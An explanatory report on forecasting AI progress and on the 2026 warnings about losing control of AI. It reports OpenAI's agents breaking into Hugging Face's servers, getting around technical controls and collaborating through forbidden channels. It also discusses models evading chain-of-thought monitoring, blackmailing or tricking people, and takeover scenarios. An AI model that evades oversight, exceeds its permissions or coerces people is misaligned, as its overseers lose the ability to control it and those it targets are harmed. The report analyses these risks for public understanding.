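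All these methods also require someone to choose the ability in advance. Wei and colleagues thought it likely that nobody knew every task existing models could do, let alone future ones. Hints could have improved a forecast of how well OpenAI's models would do on ExploitGym, but they would not have prompted anyone to ask whether agents would set up a message board. A forecast of what a given amount of computing power will make possible also doesn't give a date, because that depends in part on how soon a developer uses that much.

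### Easy questions that strong models get wrong

Even a good forecast of a model's score doesn't show which questions it will get right. Difficulty is a useful guide with people, since someone who can do calculus can almost certainly count. But models can do some very hard tasks and fail at some very easy ones, a pattern AI researchers have called a "jagged frontier" since 2023.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people can answer. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three close variants.

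The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, and given several chances they could solve every group of questions. But when Kelly's team required a model to be right every time, across repeated attempts and variants, the five solved an average of 85.8% of groups. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*), while one of the other models solved 18.6%. The best models could therefore answer these questions, but not consistently.

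Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found a larger gap on 2,876 visual questions that people had shown they could answer. The best of eight models got 65.6% right, even with three attempts at each question.

Neither result shows how often models fail at easy questions in general, because both teams looked for questions that are hard for models. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. A failure also had to seem absurd for such a capable model. The exam is therefore better evidence that surprising failures exist than of how common they are.

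It is also hard to identify which questions a particular model will fail. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gave models 2,365 easy science questions in 32 set-ups, varying the wording, the order of the options and the number of examples. With a single set-up, the measure of which questions were hard for a model had a reliability of at most 0.65 out of 1, meaning that at least 35% of the apparent differences in difficulty did not carry over to other set-ups. Averaging all 32 raised the reliability to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than guessing.

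Small error rates add up over a long task, so an agent that fails at easy steps may be unable to complete a long plan without a mistake, but it may still manage the hardest step. Kelly and colleagues point out that AI has contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. For a security team, a model's failure to count coffee mugs is therefore very weak evidence about whether it could find a flaw in their server.

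## How well have forecasters anticipated AI progress?

Forecasters have predicted the next year's scores on established benchmarks fairly well, but they have missed some of the most important events by many years. Most of them can't train small models to test their ideas, as developers can, and instead rely on published results, past trends and judgment. Several groups have now recorded enough forecasts to compare with what happened.

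### A tournament in 2022

In 2022, 169 people made predictions about threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators gave that name to the most accurate 2% of forecasters in an earlier tournament on world politics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

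By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and four of those were about AI's results on difficult tests. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
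| MMLU, exam questions on 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But a model that does well on competition problems will probably do well at the Olympiad too, so the table is better evidence of one large mistake about the pace of AI than of four separate mistakes.

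The same forecasters were too optimistic about green energy, so general pessimism about technology does not explain their mistake about AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as was actually captured.

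Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suits both rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

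The superforecasters may have misjudged AI because part of their skill is remembering that dramatic events are rare. That habit helps with most political questions but makes forecasts less accurate in a field that is changing quickly. The results don't settle the argument about long-run dangers, because participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

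### A survey about 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, asked its readers to predict AI progress by the end of the year. Half of the 421 respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the forecasts with the results.

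| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
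| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two rows have a second starting figure because OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, while the survey was being prepared or was open.

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The others were further off relative to the change being predicted. On Cybench, respondents expected a rise of 27 percentage points, but the actual rise was 47. On SWE-Bench, they expected a rise of about 16 points from o3's level, but the actual rise was nine.

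Few respondents explained their Cybench forecasts, but those who did made two kinds of mistake. Some judged the tasks hard and did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because the scores would attract scrutiny, so their forecasts depended as much on what companies would disclose as on what models could do.

The survey's forecasts were furthest off on revenue. Its starting figure for annualized revenue (the current rate of sales expressed as an amount per year) was out of date because it used OpenAI's sales from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, which would have meant at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting figure, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

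Survey respondents also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median estimate was 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and OpenAI raised both ratings. It also raised its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, for which the median estimate was only 30%. OpenAI's rules called for the higher rating if a model could either invent a truly new kind of threat or give meaningful help to somebody with basic training. Many respondents had argued, probably correctly, that a model could not invent such a threat, but they underestimated how soon one would be able to give that help.

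Respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 predicted AI progress about as accurately as those who expected them later. A person can foresee fast progress on benchmarks and still think benchmarks are weak evidence of how soon AI will replace human workers.

### A scenario that ran too fast

Some forecasters have overestimated the pace of AI progress. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over all programming work early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimated that progress on its numerical measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

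The scenario predicted that the best SWE-Bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario and AI Digest's respondents both overestimated progress on the same programming benchmark, but neither overestimated revenue.

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. The AI Futures Project first averaged the predictions within each category, such as revenue or computing power, then combined the categories. Counting every prediction equally gives 75%, because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The group preferred the lower figure because it cares more about what models can do than about how many chips they use. The choice is reasonable, but the group was grading its own work, and another grader might have chosen differently.

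If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated programming to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moves the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. These dates are based only on results from 2025, and there were some much larger surprises at the start of 2026.

### Forecasts that expired early

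A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR estimates it by giving models software tasks of different lengths and fitting a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve might be

chance of success = 1 / (1 + t/h),

where t is the time an expert needs and h is the 50% time horizon. If h is 12 hours, the model succeeds at 12-hour tasks half the time and at three-hour tasks 80% of the time. Its 80% time horizon is therefore three hours. In practice, METR also estimates how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, so the ratio between the two horizons varies.

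On January 14, 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. The horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. That trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Cotra went higher in case it had steepened. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

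Going from five hours to 24 takes 2.3 doublings, compared with 4.3 to reach 100. Because of one new model, an experienced forecaster came to expect almost twice as much progress in the year, measured in doublings.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organizations who regularly make forecasts about AI. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, participants predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, close to what both groups had forecast for the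 end of the year (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on April 7, before the panel began, but METR had not yet published a measurement of it. Some of the surprise therefore came from the delay between building a model and testing it publicly. A panelist who had read about Mythos Preview's other results could have guessed that the 1.5-hour record was out of date.

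The panel's longer forecast is stranger, because it implies that progress will slow after 2026. The median expert expected models' 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the remaining eight months of 2026, and to reach eight hours by 2030. Each increase is a little over one doubling, so the experts' medians imply that the second will take three or four years. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which is more consistent with their forecast for 2026 but still implies a slowdown.

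### The Mythos Preview jump

A time horizon covers one kind of work. To compare models more broadly, researchers combine many benchmarks into a capability index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that each model has a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, with

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

If a is 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. The researchers used a program to find the values of C, D and a that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test. However, the formula treats capability as a single number, which Ho and his co-authors say is "of course not the case". For example, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on programming, and several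 did worse on a test using images.

Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of this index. Anthropic calculates its own using some internal benchmarks, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the developer's report on a new model) fits a straight line to eight of the company's leading models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it, which at that rate puts the model roughly five months ahead of the trend.

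Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored only about one point above the line, or less than a month ahead, which is within the margin of error. It was also less capable than Mythos Preview, so its score does not cancel the jump, but it is evidence against a sudden speedup across all of Anthropic's models. Some outsiders suspected that Mythos Preview was just larger than the Opus models. If so, the jump may have been a single step up rather than the start of a steeper trend.

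Anthropic also estimated how much its progress had accelerated. If the change began with Opus 4.5, the index's rate of increase nearly doubled, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it began with Opus 4.6, the rate more than quadrupled, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. So few models came after either starting point that the estimate depended mainly on which one Anthropic chose.

### Why progress is hard to measure

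The tests are running out of difficult tasks. METR's collection had only 19 software tasks that would take a person over eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the model's time horizon therefore ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or nearly two years of progress at the 2019 to 2025 rate. Cotra doubted that METR could create enough long tasks to measure the best models through the end of 2026, so it may never be possible to check the revised forecast properly.

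Replacing a test can also make progress look faster than it is if forecasters combine the old and new results without adjusting for the change. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had measured with both an old and a new version of its tasks. A doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, although with only seven models the true figure could be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.39.

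Costa also found that only seven of 62 models had public estimates of both the computing power used in training and the time horizon. Closed models usually lacked an estimate of computing power, and open models always lacked one of the time horizon. Forecasters therefore have very little data for estimating how much a tenfold increase in computing power adds to the time horizon. METR's time-horizon work supplied 73% of the measurements in Costa's collection, so if METR's tasks are unrepresentative, most of the record is unrepresentative in the same way.

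Better tests would not solve a more basic problem, which Lewis (2026) discusses at length in *General capability*. Saying that progress is speeding up requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains, just as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. No measure of AI capability is known to have this property. If one person scores six out of ten on a math test and another scores four, the first is probably better at math, but it would be absurd to say they are 50% better.

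The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 looks much larger in hours than in doublings. The time horizon rose from five hours to 12, so this one release added more hours than all earlier AI research combined. The same increase is about 1.3 doublings, or some eight months of progress at the old rate. The measurements don't show which description is closer to how much better the model became.

The capability index has risen in roughly a straight line, while the time horizon curves steeply upward over the same period. Depending on which graph they see, readers may expect steady improvement or explosive growth. Ho and his co-authors found that a simple formula converts one measure into the other fairly well. Adding 0.55 units to their index, about a year's progress, multiplies the predicted time horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6.

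Being good at chess is almost the same thing as winning games, so the gap between two players' Elo ratings translates directly into an expected result. Writing software has no opponent, and a higher score on a programming test doesn't translate into an expected result in this way.

It is still possible to detect a change of pace on a particular measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to early results on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the four, progress sped up around 2024, when reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, which allowed only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

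Several curves fitted the faster measures about equally well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. The three measures also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Lewis suggests that some of the apparent acceleration could come from the tests themselves, because people design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. This is a fair warning about the size of the change, but it doesn't explain why the break coincides with a known change in training.

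### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematical problems avoid the question of scale because a result has either been proved or it hasn't. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely AI was to solve another, or to help substantially in solving one. *Wave 2* (2025) reports median forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

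Many of the more confident panelists cited Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Skeptics answered that Olympiad questions take an afternoon and use known techniques, while these problems can take a whole career. One skeptic quoted the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about them.

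In September 2026, OpenAI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* explains that the hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function equals zero. Those points determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and independent groups confirmed it the day after its release.

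Shortly before the announcement, the typical forecast on the prediction website Metaculus was that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would come in 2035, down from the 2040s in July. Thirty-five days before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050". The blogger Zvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many people on Metaculus don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026.

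Forecasters had also had a warning on October 6, when OpenAI announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians regarded as a step toward the full one. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see even that in his lifetime. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, he called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking". Forecasters predicted earlier dates after each advance, but not early enough to anticipate the next one.

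AI did not foresee it either. By July 2026, AI forecasters had matched superforecasters on a regularly updated set of questions, and in September one won a seasonal Metaculus tournament. But when someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day period, it answered 0.05% and called any figure above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

A few people did better. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt $200 at even odds that a proof would exist by the end of 2026, and won. It's hard to know how much credit a successful bet deserves, because people make many bold predictions about AI and mostly remember the ones that come true.

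The panel's forecast will be awkward to grade. Under the terms of its question, a problem is solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. A solution published in September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028, so the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be "no". Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who read the institute's rules, gave a 2% chance of a "yes" for 2027. The Brier score penalizes a forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. If the answer is "no", Mayland's penalty will be 0.0004, and an expert who said 10% will get 0.01. Both will look like excellent forecasts, although AI solved two of the problems more than a year before the deadline.

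Mayland gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median. 2030 might still pass without an official solution, since the only award so far came more than seven years after publication. A forecaster can therefore score well by correctly predicting when an institution will recognize a solution, despite being badly wrong about AI, or score poorly despite being right about AI.

After the proof, the implied chance on a real-money betting market that someone would settle P versus NP, another of the seven problems, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Zvi thought that 5% had been too low and that the new price was an overreaction.

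### What a trend can and cannot predict

Extrapolating trends has worked best for predicting scores on an existing benchmark about a year ahead, when many of its tasks remain unsolved and developers are improving models in much the same way as before. Under those conditions, the AI Digest median forecasts were often close. Forecasters have also overestimated progress, as two groups did when they predicted large gains on SWE-Bench.

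Forecasters cannot tell from a trend when it will end. The scores of earlier models did not show that reasoning models would arrive in 2024 and improve two to three times as fast. Even a forecaster who suspects that a new method is coming has to guess how much difference it will make. In January, Cotra allowed for faster progress, but by February that allowance had proved much too small.

First-time events are even harder to predict, because a forecaster has to know both how capable models will be on a given date and how capable a model must be to achieve the feat. Model capability may follow a trend, but the level required is often a guess. Before November 2026, nobody could have said what score on a capability index a model would need to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Sudden jumps in particular abilities and the circumstances in which people use a model make the guess harder.

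## What do the warnings say, and who gives them?

Most of the best-known warnings of 2026 came from people who build frontier AI, help oversee a company that does, or did the early research behind it. They agree that people could lose control of AI, but disagree about how soon this could happen, how likely it is, and what makes it hard to foresee.

### The wording before 2026

The fear is about as old as computers. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from people, according to The Korea Times. Less than a decade later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people would not be able to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives.

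In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good made the argument that many later warnings rely on. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever", as CBS News quotes him. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. His prediction was mostly hopeful. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, and the danger appears only in his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

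By 2014, warnings were putting the danger first. The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in a British newspaper that AI might one day outsmart financial markets, manipulate political leaders better than people can and develop weapons nobody understands. Unlike Good, who had compared machines with people, they described machines outmaneuvering people.

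The best-known warning of 2023 was a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, signed by more than 350 researchers and executives, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. It said that reducing the danger of AI wiping out humanity should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to *Taking control* (2023). The sentence gives no cause, date or probability, so people could sign it whether they feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus or that AI would seize power by itself.

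*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024) was more specific about the cause. It separated social harms and malicious use from an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems. Hugging Face's loss of control over some of its servers in July 2026 would not count as irreversible, because the company regained control of them.

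### A report for governments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is part of a series commissioned by the countries that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. More than 100 experts contributed, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. The report's informal reviewers ranged from the labor economist David Autor to Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety.

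The experts' warning is the most cautious of the year's major warnings. They concluded that AI systems showed early signs of some of the abilities needed to escape human control, but not at a level that would make escape possible. They called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous", according to The Korea Times. They published their conclusions in February, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

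The experts call the choice this leaves to governments the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may impose rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for better evidence, they may get it only after the damage is done. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* gives two reasons the evidence is poor. Developers can't reliably predict every ability that will emerge in training, and tests before release often fail to show how a model will behave once millions of people are using it.

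The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no specific policy recommendations. Every other warning discussed here came with a request.

### Two essays from inside the companies

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *An Alien Mind* on September 6. In it, he recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him and a colleague that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. They wondered how to alert people.

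The uncertainty Pachocki stresses most is how a model will apply the values it learned in training to situations unlike any it has met. One of his examples is the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents followed a rule against tricking people into giving them access but ignored the spirit of other values they had been taught.

OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. Pachocki writes that this is becoming less reliable because newer models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, are better at manipulating what they write, and can do more without writing anything. He therefore expects models to become harder to understand as they become more capable. He also expects some agents to pursue their own objectives and to get people's cooperation "by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing them".

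Pachocki gives no probability and no date more precise than "the next few years". He hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. But he also says the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this reasoning circular. Pachocki himself says the need for defenses must not become an excuse for recklessness.

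Six days later, Amodei (2026) also called for a slowdown, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says two things changed his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He argues that a more capable swarm of agents with the same misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to 12 months such a swarm could be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

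Amodei's warning depends less on surprise than Pachocki's does. He starts with behavior that has already occurred and asks what AI that behaves this way could do with the extra capability he expects within a year. The main uncertainty is whether people can understand AI well enough to keep up with it.

He asks frontier companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. He also asks companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and asks democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Altman replied that he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*.

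Amodei does not want to stop AI development. Although he signed the 2023 statement on extinction, he writes that proposals to slow down made little sense that year because the models were too weak to learn much from. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In November, Amodei (2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but proposed laws that would include speed limits on AI's role in improving itself.

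### OpenAI's "warning shot"

OpenAI used the phrase "warning shot" twice in its August account of the Hugging Face attack, to make two different claims. It first described the attack as evidence of what had already happened, that agents without proper safeguards "are now able to" get around technical controls, collaborate through forbidden channels and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. It later described the attack as a sign of what could happen next, because today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents".

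OpenAI called the attack a warning "for us and for the world" and added that many other developers' models would soon be as capable. If that is right, other companies need to hear the warning. This framing also presents a failure at one company as a problem for the whole industry, although OpenAI did write that the incident should never have occurred.

### Christiano and Hinton in Toronto

The most alarming of these warnings came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback. He gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series on AI safety, on November 9–11. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In a takeover, AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and a person trying to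 stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military.

Christiano said that any number he gave would be a subjective opinion, because he had no quantitative model and no set of similar past events to count. He thought the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could. He hoped the real probability was much lower because they won't do that, but he still considered it "exceptionally high".

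In September he had been more exact, putting the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), which cites Gizmodo. A steady 4% a year would total about 12% over three years, so his figures imply that the risk rises to about 6% a year in the second and third years. Listeners in November could not tell whether by "high" he still meant 15% or something closer to 50%.

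He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die. That would make AI more likely to kill them than heart disease, cancer or any other single cause, though the probability could still be one half or less.

Besides the Hugging Face attack, he cited a benchmark of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, on which AI's success rate had risen in a year from under 2% to around 40%. He also thought AI had brought more progress in mathematics in October than the previous decade had. Over two months, he had raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds, though he had little confidence in the data. Christiano said that three METR researchers had spent weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reached a similar conclusion, but could not publish the results.

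Geoffrey Hinton, who introduced the first lecture, summed up the problem as "being intelligent and wanting what we want are two very different things". He had been telling people that AI might become smarter than them within ten years. After hearing Christiano, he said "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months" and he would tell European leaders so at a summit in Dublin that Friday, according to Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026).

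Christiano's own claim had been more qualified. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that in October he saw "a real chance" that, within six to 18 months, AI systems would exist that people would struggle to defeat if the systems wanted to escape control. Hinton's version leaves out the condition that the systems want to escape. The 18-month figure is also Christiano's estimate, so the two men's statements are not independent forecasts.

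### The warnings side by side

The first table shows who gave each warning, what they might gain or lose, and what they want.

| Warning | Position | Interest | Action asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | More than 100 experts, writing for governments | No single product at stake, though concern about AI supports research on it | None in particular |
| Pachocki | Chief scientist of OpenAI | His company aims to automate AI research | Voluntary slowdowns, then mandatory safety standards |
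| Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | His company is preparing to sell shares to the public | Evaluators inside companies, and coordinated limits on the pace of progress |
| OpenAI | Developer of the agents that attacked Hugging Face | Its reputation after the attack | Human control and stronger safeguards across the industry |
| Christiano | Board member of the OpenAI Foundation and head of the Alignment Research Center | Shares responsibility for OpenAI's safety, and runs a nonprofit that works on the problem | Probably slowing down now, with shared standards and international coordination |
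| Hinton | Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 | Co-founded the charity behind the lectures | Regulation, and a halt to building superintelligence |

The second table covers the content of the warnings.

| Warning | What is hard to predict | Time window | Probability | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Which abilities will emerge, and how models will behave after release | None | None | Research published before the July attack |
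| Pachocki | How models will apply their values in new situations | "The next few years" | None | OpenAI's internal results, the July attack and weaker monitoring |
| Amodei | Whether people can keep up with AI that improves itself | 6–12 months | None | Faster progress since the summer, and the July attack |
| OpenAI | What agents will do when they collaborate without permission | Already possible | None | The July attack |
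| Christiano | How far the conflict between people and AI will escalate | Three years, with some risk in 6–12 months | "High"; about even on the fastest path | The July attack, mathematics and freelance jobs |
| Hinton | Whether smarter machines will want what people want | Ten years, then perhaps 18 months | 10–20% that AI wipes out humanity | Christiano's lectures, and models' attempts at blackmail |

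Four of the six warnings rely on the Hugging Face attack, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence. The probabilities can't be averaged because they are for three different kinds of event. Christiano's are for a takeover, which he thinks some people might survive, while Hinton's are for extinction. In July 2025, Hinton also gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025).

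The speakers have conflicting interests. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was leading the race that Amodei wanted to slow, while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would let companies work on safety without giving up their commercial advantage. But a company about to sell shares has reason to play down the chance that its product will cause a disaster. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month, said that executives choose words that will "sound sensible" in the press and are more frightened in private.

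### What the comparisons suggest

Readers are more likely to remember the comparisons in these warnings than the conditions attached to them. The oldest comparison still in common use is with a stronger chess player, whom you can expect to win without knowing the moves. It suggests that a game is already under way, that the AI wants to beat you, and that both sides began with the same pieces. Christiano's comparison with the US military makes defeat seem just as certain, but because an army can win by force even when everyone knows what it will do next.

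"Alien mind" suggests a creature from somewhere else with purposes of its own. Pachocki uses "alien" only in his title and once near the end. He argues that AI comes from a process so unlike the one that produced human minds that nobody can assume it shares human principles. He also writes that AI can simulate parts of human behavior. Readers who picture a visitor from space may forget that a language model learned from human writing and that developers chose its rewards. Kahn goes further in his Fortune summary, describing AI as something like an alien "lifeform". Christiano spoke of "a second species".

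Hinton has compared today's AI to a cute tiger cub. The comparison makes the danger seem built in, because a cub grows into a tiger however its owner behaves. In his November essay, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI means rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He instead describes a journey through a treacherous stretch, on which people must steer well and slow down. This suggests that the destination is settled and only the route and speed are open to debate, which fits his view that stopping is infeasible.

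Calling the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents a "warning shot" encourages people to assume that a more damaging attack will follow and that there is still time to prevent it. A ship's crew fires a warning shot to miss, so that the other ship has time to turn back. OpenAI's agents were not trying to warn anyone, and they did hit Hugging Face. Christiano also used the phrase for AI's results in mathematics in October, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Those results harmed nobody, but he worried that AI research might speed up in the same way.

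"Evidence dilemma" is a much calmer phrase, and it presents the problem from a government minister's point of view. It suggests a choice between acting now and learning more, though some measures do both. For example, evaluators working inside an AI company would limit what the company could do unobserved and collect the evidence that governments lack.

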